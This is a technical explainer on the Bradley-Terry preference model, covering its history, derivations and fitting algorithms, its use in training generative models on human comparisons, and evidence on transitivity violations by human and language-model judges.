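# The Bradley-Terry preference model and its use for learning human value judgements in generative models

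## Comparisons, scores and generative models

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each item has an unobserved numerical score, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had described an equivalent method for ranking chess players in 1929, and the Elo ratings that chess players use today are closely related.

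The Bradley-Terry model has since become a standard tool in machine learning. A generative model is a neural network that learns from a large collection of text, images or other data and then produces new examples. Nobody can write a formula that predicts which of its outputs people will find helpful, beautiful or acceptable. Developers therefore show people two outputs at a time, record which one they choose, and use the Bradley-Terry model to turn those choices into scores. They then train the generative model to produce outputs with higher scores.

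### Two preference pairs

The unit of data is a preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The preferred poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and starts all eight lines with g. The rejected one opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks the rule. Lambert ran GPT-4.5-Preview once with the rule in the prompt and once without, so the labels come from the prompts used, not from a person's choice. More often a judge, usually a person, reads both outputs and picks one.

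Suppose a judge compares two images generated from the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door". One has the right colours but an oval front wheel, and the other shows a flawless bicycle in front of a green door. The judge has to weigh one fault against the other, but the dataset records only which image they chose.

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.17 million comparisons of images that share a prompt. Some came from earlier selections by users of the image generator Midjourney. For the rest, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair on its looks, its match to the prompt and its overall coherence. These annotators first had to judge at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly, as labelled by professional artists, but their agreement still averaged only 76.5%. From the annotated pairs, Ma and colleagues used only those with annotator confidence above 95% to train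 their scoring network, which excluded the most contested choices.

### Why people compare instead of rating

Ratings can give more information than comparisons. If a judge gives one reply 4 out of 5 and another 2, the scores show which is better and roughly how good each one is. But people use the scale differently. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) argues for asking people to compare items because some raters habitually mark high or low, and their biases may drift over time. When a severe judge compares two items, the severity applies to both and so doesn't affect which one the judge prefers.

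However, a choice between two items carries less information than a numerical score. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both methods on a variety of tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Comparisons were less noisy per answer than scores and typically faster to collect, but they gave a more accurate final estimate only when the difference in noise was large enough.

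*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that comparisons are better than ratings for putting items in order. Fifteen experts assessed 150 Chinese paintings both ways, scoring each from 1 to 5 and comparing paintings within a category. Their rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, an index of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap tended to be wider for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements.

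The comparisons ranked the paintings on a scale with arbitrary units and no threshold for "good". To convert this ranking to the 1–5 scale, Zhao and colleagues had to use some ratings again, taking as anchors paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Without these anchors, the average gap between the scores produced by two standard methods of converting comparisons grew from 0.157 to 0.282 points.

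Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practising lawyers judge work on 30 legal tasks. They prompted a language model to write each piece of work at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. Pooled comparisons had a mean rank correlation of 0.908 with that order (1 is perfect), against 0.150 for scores from a detailed rubric. The gap was much smaller for individual judgements, at 0.669 for comparisons and 0.542 for rubric scores, where chance would give about 0.5. A good part of the advantage therefore came from pooling. Comparing also took the lawyers less than half as long as scoring. However, a rubric is a checklist of criteria, and a plain rating out of five might have done better or worse. There is little evidence on plain ratings of art. In a five-person survey in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a comparison took about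 14 seconds and a rating about 25, but comparing raised agreement for some raters and lowered it for others.

Side-by-side judging also has faults. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models acting as judges, found that it amplifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. A choice also does not record how sure the judge was. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to choose between two generated images 60 times each and to state their confidence. On average, they reported low confidence in about ten of the 60 choices. A dataset that keeps only the choices does not distinguish those ten from the rest. It also does not show whether either option was good, since, as Lambert points out, both answers in a pair can be wrong.

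### Odds and the logistic function

The difference between two scores can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Log-odds connect the two because they have no upper or lower limit. If a judge prefers A to B with probability p, the odds in favour of A are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 (three to one). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when the judge is equally likely to choose either, positive when the judge leans towards A and negative when the judge leans towards B.

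The logistic function, which programmers often call the sigmoid, goes back from log-odds to a probability:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For x = 1, e⁻¹ is about 0.368, and 1 / 1.368 is about 0.731. Two other values come out the same way:

| Log-odds x | Odds eˣ | Probability σ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.953 |

In the Bradley-Terry model, x is A's score minus B's. Swapping A and B changes the sign of x, so a probability of p becomes 1 − p. The curve flattens as x grows, so raising x from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only about 3.

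### Which generators can compute a probability

Some methods of training on preferences require the probability that the generator assigns to a particular output, such as the rejected poem, and not just the ability to produce outputs.

A language model can compute the probability of a text exactly. At every position, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, given everything before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, by the chain rule of probability, which Xiao and Zhu (2026) take as their starting point in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. Suppose a reply consists of three tokens, the last being the marker that ends it, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The reply then has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. In practice, programmers add logarithms, here −0.69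 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41, because the product of several hundred small numbers is too small for a computer to store reliably. The calculation takes little computation, since one pass through the network gives the distributions for every position in a finished text.

Images are harder to handle because most image generators treat pixel values as continuous, so any single image has probability zero. The useful quantity is instead the density, which is the probability per unit of volume around that image. A generator has an explicit density if it can compute this number (or, for text, the probability) for any given output. An implicit generator can produce samples but cannot compute their densities.

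The generative adversarial network, or GAN, is the standard implicit generator. One network turns random noise into an image in a single step, while a second learns to tell these images from real ones, and the two are trained against each other. Computing the density of a given image would require finding every noise input that produces it and working out how the network stretches space around each, which GANs have no mechanism to do. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds that the density of an implicit generator may not exist.

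Diffusion models fall in between. During training, noise gradually destroys real images and a network learns to reverse the process, so that it can generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Lai and colleagues class these models as explicit, but only approximately so, because training uses a lower bound on the log-density. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that even summing this bound over all the noise levels takes hundreds to thousands of passes through the network for one image.

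The alternative is to treat generation as a smooth flow that carries a noise point x₀ to an image x₁ with velocity v. The log-density of the image is then

log p₁(x₁) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫ div v dt

where p₀ is the known density of the noise and the integral runs along the path from x₀ to x₁. The divergence, div v, is the rate at which the flow spreads neighbouring points apart; where points spread, the density falls. Ai and colleagues put the cost of an accurate answer at 100 to 1,000 network evaluations. A preference dataset can hold a million pairs, and training would have to repeat the calculation as the network changed. Developers therefore tend to use a surrogate likelihood, a computable quantity that takes the place of the density.

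The density is even harder to obtain from few-step generators, which learn to jump along the diffusion path in one or a handful of steps, often by imitating a slower model. Most of them learn where the path ends but not how much space stretches along the way, which is needed to compute the density. Ai and colleagues restored the density by training the network to predict the accumulated divergence together with the jump, and tested the method on images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. *StAD* (2026) also aims to compute likelihoods quickly for diffusion and flow models. Few-step generators can therefore retain a density, though most still behave as implicit generators.

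### Latent diffusion and the two meanings of "latent"

Many image generators run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image. An encoder network turns the image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called its latent, and a decoder network turns such a grid back into an image. In the first Stable Diffusion models, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels became a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, 48 times fewer numbers than the original. Developers train the encoder and decoder before the diffusion model and then leave them fixed.

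Training the generator itself starts with the latent of a real image, mixed with a random amount of noise. A third network, the denoiser, receives the noised latent, the noise level and the text prompt, and learns to predict the noise. Generating a new image needs no encoder because it starts from a grid of pure noise. The denoiser removes a little noise at a time, guided by the prompt, and the decoder converts the clean latent into pixels.

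Any density such a model provides is over latents. The decoder maps the latent space into a pixel space with many more dimensions, so the pictures it can produce lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and a distribution confined to that surface has no ordinary density over pixels.

"Latent" here refers to a latent space, the internal coordinates in which a network represents outputs. Statisticians also call a quantity latent if they infer it without observing it, as with the score in the Bradley-Terry model. Both senses can apply at once, as when a network takes the thousands of coordinates of an image's latent as input and outputs one latent score. In the diffusion literature, "score" often has a different meaning, unrelated to preferences. It is the gradient of the log-density, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable.

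### KL divergence and the usual training sequence

Training on preferences changes a generator's distribution over outputs, and developers want to limit the change. Their usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and after training it answers "yes" 80% of the time. With the trained model as p and the original as q, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. It also depends on their order, and exchanging p and q here gives about 0.22.

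Language model training usually begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a far smaller set of instructions with good responses; Xiao and Zhu mention tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. Developers then collect preference pairs, which Lambert advises should ideally compare outputs from the model they are about to train. They can use the pairs to fit a reward model, a network that learns to score any output, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The generator being trained is called the policy. A KL penalty, weighted by beta, keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from the start of this stage. Alternatively, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves,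 without a separate reward model. Teams often repeat the collection and training, and Lambert counts 14 stages of preference collection for Meta's Llama 2.

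## The Bradley-Terry formula and how its scores are fitted

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item i a positive number πᵢ, its strength. The probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

"Beats" is a word from sport, and here it means only that the judge preferred i. An item's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, sᵢ = ln πᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by πᵢ gives 1 / (1 + πⱼ/πᵢ), and πⱼ/πᵢ equals e raised to the power −(sᵢ − sⱼ). The formula is therefore the logistic function of a difference in scores:

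P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The ratio of two items' strengths is the odds that the judge prefers the first item to the second, and the difference between the items' scores is the log of those odds.

Suppose judges compare three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C, 30 times per pair. A beats B 20–10, B beats C 20–10 and A beats C 24–6. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C reproduce these results exactly. They give A a 4/6 chance of beating B, B a 2/3 chance of beating C, and A a 4/5 chance of beating C, which correspond to 20, 20 and 24 wins in 30.

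The fit is exact because the odds multiply. A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, so under the model A must be a 4-to-1 favourite over C. If A had beaten C only 20–10, no set of strengths would have matched all three results. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), the statistician I. J. Good derived the whole model from this multiplication of odds in 1955.

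### From chess to taste tests

The formula first appeared in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), where Zermelo used it to rank chess players in tournaments in which some pairs had met more often than others. His example was the New York tournament of 1924. The paper had little influence for decades, as Glickman recounts in *Introductory note to 1928*. The researchers who revived the subject in the 1950s did not cite it and may not have known of it.

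Bradley and Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952 while working on taste tests. Bradley explains in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that people judge tastes and smells more easily when they have few samples to consider at a time. In one of the 1952 examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each taster judged every pair five times. The first taster preferred diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second preferred it in seven. In the pooled data, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, which is not clear evidence of a difference between them.

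The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the formula from a general theory of choice in 1959. Some authors therefore call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

### Derivation from Luce's ratio rule

Luce's theory covers choices from a set of any size. Let P_T(i) be the probability that a judge picks item i from the full set T. Luce's choice axiom fixes what happens when the judge has to pick from a smaller set S:

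P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ P_T(k), summing over the items k in S

Removing options thus rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and leaves their ratios unchanged. Suppose a judge choosing among three answers picks A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. Without C, the probabilities of A and B add up to 6/7, so A's becomes (4/7) / (6/7) = 2/3.

The Bradley-Terry formula is the case of the axiom where S contains only i and j. If πᵢ is defined as P_T(i), the probability of choosing i over j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Luce argued for the axiom only for simple decisions. Hamilton and colleagues note that he expected the result to depend on how people grouped the options when they narrowed down a complex choice in several stages.

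### Derivation from noisy utilities

The formula also follows from a picture of what happens inside the judge. Each item has a fixed score, but the judge's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next:

uᵢ = sᵢ + εᵢ

The judge picks the item with the larger u, its utility on that occasion. The result is the Bradley-Terry model if the errors ε are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail:

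P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ)

A short proof appears in Yellott (1977), *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. It starts from a random waiting time Y that exceeds y with probability e⁻ʸ. The quantity −ln Y has exactly the Gumbel distribution, because −ln Y ≤ x whenever Y ≥ e⁻ˣ. The utility of item i is then

uᵢ = ln πᵢ − ln Yᵢ = ln(πᵢ / Yᵢ)

so the judge prefers whichever item has the smaller value of Yᵢ/πᵢ. That value is also a random waiting time, and it exceeds t with probability exp(−πᵢt). The choice is now a race between two alarms that go off at random, with rates πᵢ and πⱼ. For item i to win at time t, its alarm must go off then and the other must still be silent:

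P(i beats j) = ∫ πᵢ exp(−πᵢt) exp(−πⱼt) dt = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. With rates of 4 and 2, A's alarm goes off first two times out of three. A race with more alarms leads to Luce's rule for larger sets.

Yellott found a reason for using the Gumbel distribution other than convenience. If someone is choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, their chance of picking coffee should presumably stay the same when they are offered ten identical servings of each instead. Among models with independent errors of the same shape, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this.

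Pairwise comparisons can't show that a judge's errors follow a Gumbel distribution, because the Bradley-Terry model only requires the difference between two errors to be logistic. Yellott proved that other error distributions also meet this requirement. Telling these distributions apart requires judges to choose from three or more items.

### Thurstone's Gaussian version and Elo ratings

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed the idea of noisy impressions in 1927, with errors that follow the Gaussian (normal) distribution. If the unit of measurement is the standard deviation of the difference between two errors, his model is

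P(i beats j) = Φ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. Its curve has almost the same shape as the logistic function, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data very similarly. In the running example, Thurstone's model would take the two 20–10 results and predict that A beats C 80.6% of the time, against 80% under Bradley-Terry. Thirty comparisons could not separate those predictions.

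The models differ more for lopsided contests. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that C will beat A about once in 360 comparisons, and Thurstone's model predicts about once in 2,000. A dataset would need many comparisons between very unequal items to show which is right. Bradley-Terry's logistic formula is easier to work with because it needs no integral, and Bradley preferred the model because statisticians had extended it in more ways.

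Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry formula with different units. The physicist Arpad Elo's system came into use in American chess in the early 1960s, and the World Chess Federation adopted it about a decade later. In its logistic form, the expected result for a player rated R_A against one rated R_B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

One unit of Bradley-Terry score therefore equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Doubling an item's strength adds about 120 points, so A's rating would be 120 points above B's and 241 above C's. The main difference is that Elo's method adjusts a player's rating after each game, in proportion to the actual result minus the expected one, rather than refitting the ratings to all past games. This suits players whose ability changes.

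### Maximum likelihood and the win equations

In practice the strengths are unknown, and the task is to work back from the results. Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j, and nᵢⱼ the number of times judges compared the two. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. The logarithm of that product is the log-likelihood:

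ℓ = Σ wᵢⱼ ln σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where the sum counts i beating j and j beating i separately. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the scores that make ℓ as large as possible, which are the scores under which the observed results would have been most probable.

To find them, consider a small increase in sᵢ. If p is the current probability that i beats j, each win over j raises ℓ at a rate of 1 − p, and each loss lowers it at a rate of p. Adding these up gives i's observed wins minus its expected wins. At the maximum this must be zero for every item:

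Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The log-likelihood is concave, meaning that it has no separate lower peaks where a search could get stuck. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 satisfy all three equations in the running example:

| Answer | Observed wins | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 + 24 = 44 | 30 × 4/6 + 30 × 4/5 = 44 |
| B | 10 + 20 = 30 | 30 × 2/6 + 30 × 2/3 = 30 |
| C | 6 + 10 = 16 | 30 × 1/5 + 30 × 1/3 = 16 |

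When the number of comparisons per pair is fixed, the fitted strengths depend only on each item's total wins. Suppose A had beaten both B and C 22–8, and B had beaten C 22–8. The totals would still be 44, 30 and 16, so the strengths would still be 4 : 2 : 1, although the model's predictions would now be slightly wrong for every pair. Even a cycle in which A beats B 30–0, B beats C 30–0 and C beats A 16–14 gives the same totals and therefore the same strengths.

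Checking the individual pairs after fitting is therefore worthwhile. Bradley did so for a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The versions won 66, 205, 56 and 45 times, and the model's expected totals matched these to within 0.03. The individual pairs matched less closely. For example, version 1 beat version 2 in 28 of 140 comparisons, while the model predicted 24.1 wins. A chi-squared test, which measures whether such gaps are larger than chance would produce, gave no reason to doubt the model. Nobody had compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but their fitted strengths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that version 3 would win 62% of the time.

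In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it did not, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

### Zermelo's iteration and Newman's faster one

Each win equation involves the unknown strengths of several items at once, and in general no formula gives the solution directly. Zermelo started from a guess and improved it repeatedly:

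new πᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

Each update multiplies an item's strength by its observed wins divided by its expected wins. If all three answers start with a strength of 1, A's expected wins are 30 out of 60 comparisons. A won 44, so its strength rises to 44/30, or about 1.47. The procedure then updates B and C in turn, using the latest strengths of the other answers, and repeats the cycle until the strengths stop changing.

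The method is reliable but slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equations into a different update:

new πᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

This update weights each win and each loss by how unlikely it was, then multiplies the old strength by the weighted wins divided by the weighted losses. At the start every result has probability one half, so A's strength becomes 22/8, or 2.75, which is much closer to its final value relative to the others. The table shows the ratio A : B : C after each full pass.

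| Pass | Zermelo | Newman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42 : 1.82 : 1 | 3.58 : 2.18 : 1 |
| 2 | 3.27 : 2.06 : 1 | 4.06 : 1.98 : 1 |
| 3 | 3.65 : 2.07 : 1 | 3.99 : 2.00 : 1 |

Newman proved that both iterations converge to the same answer whenever a finite one exists. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, the older method took 1,270 passes on average and the new one took 12. The gain varied on real data. The count fell from 911 passes to 22 for 9,097 photographs of faces that people had compared by apparent age, but only from 49 to 15 for a season of American football. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extended the approach to contests between more than two items and reported speed-ups of roughly 5 to 400 times.

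General-purpose software can also fit the scores because, as Glickman points out, the model is a form of logistic regression, with one coefficient per item and inputs of +1 and −1 for the two items in a comparison. Newton's method, a standard way of fitting such regressions, is typically fastest for a handful of items, but the computation per step grows with the cube of the number of items, so it becomes impractical for thousands. A reward model uses the same likelihood but replaces the list of separate scores with the output of a neural network.

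### Scores have no natural zero

Multiplying every strength by the same constant leaves the win probabilities unchanged. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 still give A a probability of 40/60 against B, because the factor of 10 cancels. Multiplying the strengths by 10 adds ln 10 to every score, which leaves the differences between scores unchanged. The data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, so a score of zero has no meaning by itself.

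Multiplying the scores changes the odds. Doubling every score squares the odds, so odds of 2 to 1 in favour of A over B would become 4 to 1, and the fit would be worse. The size of the difference between two scores is therefore meaningful. Bradley and Terry recommended in 1952 using the logarithms of the strengths for any comparison of items. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) quotes this passage and criticises Zermelo for not recognising this.

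Analysts need a convention to report definite numbers. Bradley and Terry made the strengths sum to 1, which gives 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143 in the example. Newman makes their product 1, which gives 2, 1 and 0.5. Under Newman's convention, a strength is the odds of beating an average item, which has strength 1. Analysts can also choose one item as a reference and set its score to zero.

The choice of convention affects the apparent uncertainty of individual scores but not the predicted probabilities. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) proved in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that the total variance of the scores is smallest when they sum to zero, which is equivalent to Newman's convention. If scores are instead measured relative to a reference item that judges have rarely compared, that item's uncertainty spreads to all the others.

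### When no finite scores fit

Suppose A had won all 60 of its comparisons. Its expected wins would have to equal 60, but the model never gives a probability of exactly 1, so any finite score for A is too low. Raising the score always increases the likelihood, so the estimate goes to infinity. The score of an item that always loses goes to minus infinity for the same reason. The other scores may still be informative. B and C would keep their ratio of 2 : 1, which follows from their own 20–10 result.

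The mathematician Lester Ford stated the general condition in 1957. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from every winner to the item it beat, it must be possible to follow arrows from any item to any other. Wu and colleagues describe the two ways this can fail. Either nobody has compared items from one group with items from the other, so the groups' relative position is unknown, or one group has won every comparison between them.

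Planning the comparisons carefully does not rule out the second case, because Ford's condition can be checked only once the results are in, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), the maximum likelihood estimate for Thurstone's model also fails to exist when the condition is not met.

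A common remedy is to add a small amount of invented data. Newman gives every item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an average opponent. This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any results, that an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If there are only two items and A has beaten B 30–0, the fitted strength ratio becomes about 40 instead of infinity, and A's predicted chance of winning is 97.6%. The results show that A is much stronger, but the figure of 40 depends as much on the invented games as on the real ones.

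### How many comparisons are enough

Even when the fit exists, it is only an estimate. The answers' 4 : 2 : 1 strengths match the observed results exactly, but another 90 comparisons would almost certainly produce different totals. In Wu and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty, a pair that judges compare n times contributes information of n × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other. This is largest when the items are evenly matched, while a result that was nearly certain beforehand adds little information about how far apart the items are.

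The direct comparisons between A and B contribute 30 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 6.7, to the information about the difference in their scores. Their comparisons with C indirectly add 2.8, for a total of 9.5. The estimated difference is 0.69, with a standard error of 1/√9.5, or about 0.33, so the approximate 95% interval for the ratio of their strengths runs from 1.06 to 3.8. A is probably stronger than B, but it could be barely stronger or almost four times as strong.

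The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Four times as many comparisons, or 120 per pair, would halve it, and if the proportions stayed the same, the interval would narrow to 1.45–2.75. These calculations treat every comparison as independent. If the same few people made most of the comparisons, the true uncertainty would probably be larger.

Small differences take many judgements to detect. Lee (2026) estimates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that a study comparing two generative models needs about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is the distance of the true win rate from one half. This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test at the 5% level. A two-thirds preference, like that for A over B, takes about 95 judgements to detect. A 56% preference, which is a score difference of only 0.24, takes about 731.

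Differences of this size are common. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 clear choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the replies of two chatbots. In 17.6% of these pairs, the win rate was between 40% and 60%. Under the formula, a win rate in this range requires at least 263 judgements, and often many more. A study that finds no significant difference between two such models may have been too small to detect one.

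## What the model assumes about the person choosing

More comparisons make the fitted scores more precise, but they do not help if the judge chooses in a way the Bradley-Terry formula cannot describe. The formula relies on several assumptions about how a single judge behaves, and each fails in some recognisable situation. Pooling judges who disagree causes further problems, which a later section covers.

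### Odds that multiply along a chain

In the running example, odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C meant that the odds for A over C had to be 4 to 1. This relies on the assumption that one number per item captures everything that matters to the judge.

Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 20 of 30 comparisons, B to C in 20 of 30, and C to A in 20 of 30. Each answer wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, so fitting the model gives all three the same score. The fitted model then predicts 50% for every pair, although the judge favoured one answer 67% of the time in each. No set of scores can reproduce these results, because the model's odds must multiply to 1 around any loop, and the observed odds multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

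Anyone who looks only at the scores will conclude that the judge is indifferent among the three answers, and collecting more data in the same proportions would only make the equal scores look more certain. Checking the individual pairs reveals the problem, with a chi-squared statistic of 10 on one degree of freedom, a value that chance alone would exceed about once in 600 times.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) opens with this cycle. A student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet, and her choices among the three places form a 20–10 cycle. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. From nearest to farthest, the places rank ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. The totals are therefore circular even though her preferences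 at any given moment are not. Someone judging chatbot answers could produce the same totals by attending to accuracy on some occasions, clarity on others and brevity on the rest.

### Do people choose in cycles?

The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the best-known experiment on intransitive preferences in 1969. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes it and the long argument that followed. Tversky used five lotteries, a to e. At each step from a to e, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize got slightly smaller. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances were close, and the better chance when they were further apart. Someone who ignores differences in chance of up to 2/24 will prefer a to b and b to d, but d to a.

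Eighteen students took part in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight whose choices showed this pattern and gave them each of the ten pairs 20 times. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a judge picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, the judge also picks x over z at least half the time. Later analysts reached very different conclusions from the same eight people:

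| Analysis | Participants who violated weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | 5 of 8 |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985, correcting an error in Tversky's test | 1 of 8 |
| More accurate recent tests, as Ranyard and colleagues report them | 3 of 8 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014, using Bayes factors | 6 of 8 |

Regenwetter and colleagues object to the criterion itself, since the adviser violates it without ever having a circular preference. They allow a judge's ranking to change from one occasion to the next, as long as it is always a ranking. The choice probabilities must then satisfy the triangle inequality:

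P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the most allowed. If someone picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%, the total is 1.1, which is too high, even though their majority choices consistently rank A first, B second and C third. In many sets of human and animal choices, Regenwetter and colleagues found violations no more often than the roughly 5% their test would produce by chance.

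Replications of Tversky's experiment have had mixed results. Ranyard and colleagues report that in four replications, Bayesian analyses found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for about a quarter of participants. But *Risky decision making* reports that several recent attempts did not reproduce Tversky's pattern.

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to the Bradley-Terry model. The adviser's choices satisfy the triangle inequality, yet the model still can't describe them. So even if people always had some coherent ranking in mind, one set of scores might not fit their choices. The experiments do suggest that strong cycles are uncommon. Tversky designed his lotteries to provoke them and selected the people most likely to show them.

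Language models now make many of the comparisons in preference datasets, and they also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of judgements on long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These are well below the rate for a judge choosing at random, who would form a cycle in at least a quarter of triples. Some of the models' cycles may come from favouring whichever answer appears first, which is why *Pairwise or Pointwise?* varied the order of the options when testing for cycles.

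### Items that differ in one detail

Bradley-Terry requires strong stochastic transitivity, which is a stricter condition than an absence of cycles. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, the gap between A's score and C's is the sum of the two smaller gaps. The probability of choosing A over C must therefore be at least as high as both the probability of choosing A over B and the probability of choosing B over C.

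Suppose a judge compares three essays: a good one, a copy of it with a spelling mistake in the title, and a different essay that the judge likes about as much. The judge picks the clean version over the misspelt one 95% of the time, and the misspelt version over the different essay 50% of the time. The model then implies that the judge will pick the clean version over the different essay 95% of the time. The real figure would probably be only a little above 50%, because a spelling mistake decides the choice between two otherwise identical essays but hardly matters when the subject and style are different.

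In terms of the noisy utilities from the previous section, the errors are not independent. A judge in the mood for one version of the essay is also in the mood for the other, so the errors cancel and a tiny difference in score decides the choice. This dependence should matter less for outputs that differ in many ways, as separately generated replies usually do, and more for datasets that pair an image with an edited copy of itself.

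In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young tested strong stochastic transitivity on seven language models. The models repeatedly chose between items from sets of 50, picking the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than random noise around a single ordering would produce. This comparison did not assume a logistic or any other particular curve. The violations remained significant in all of these combinations when the researchers held the prompt wording and option order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

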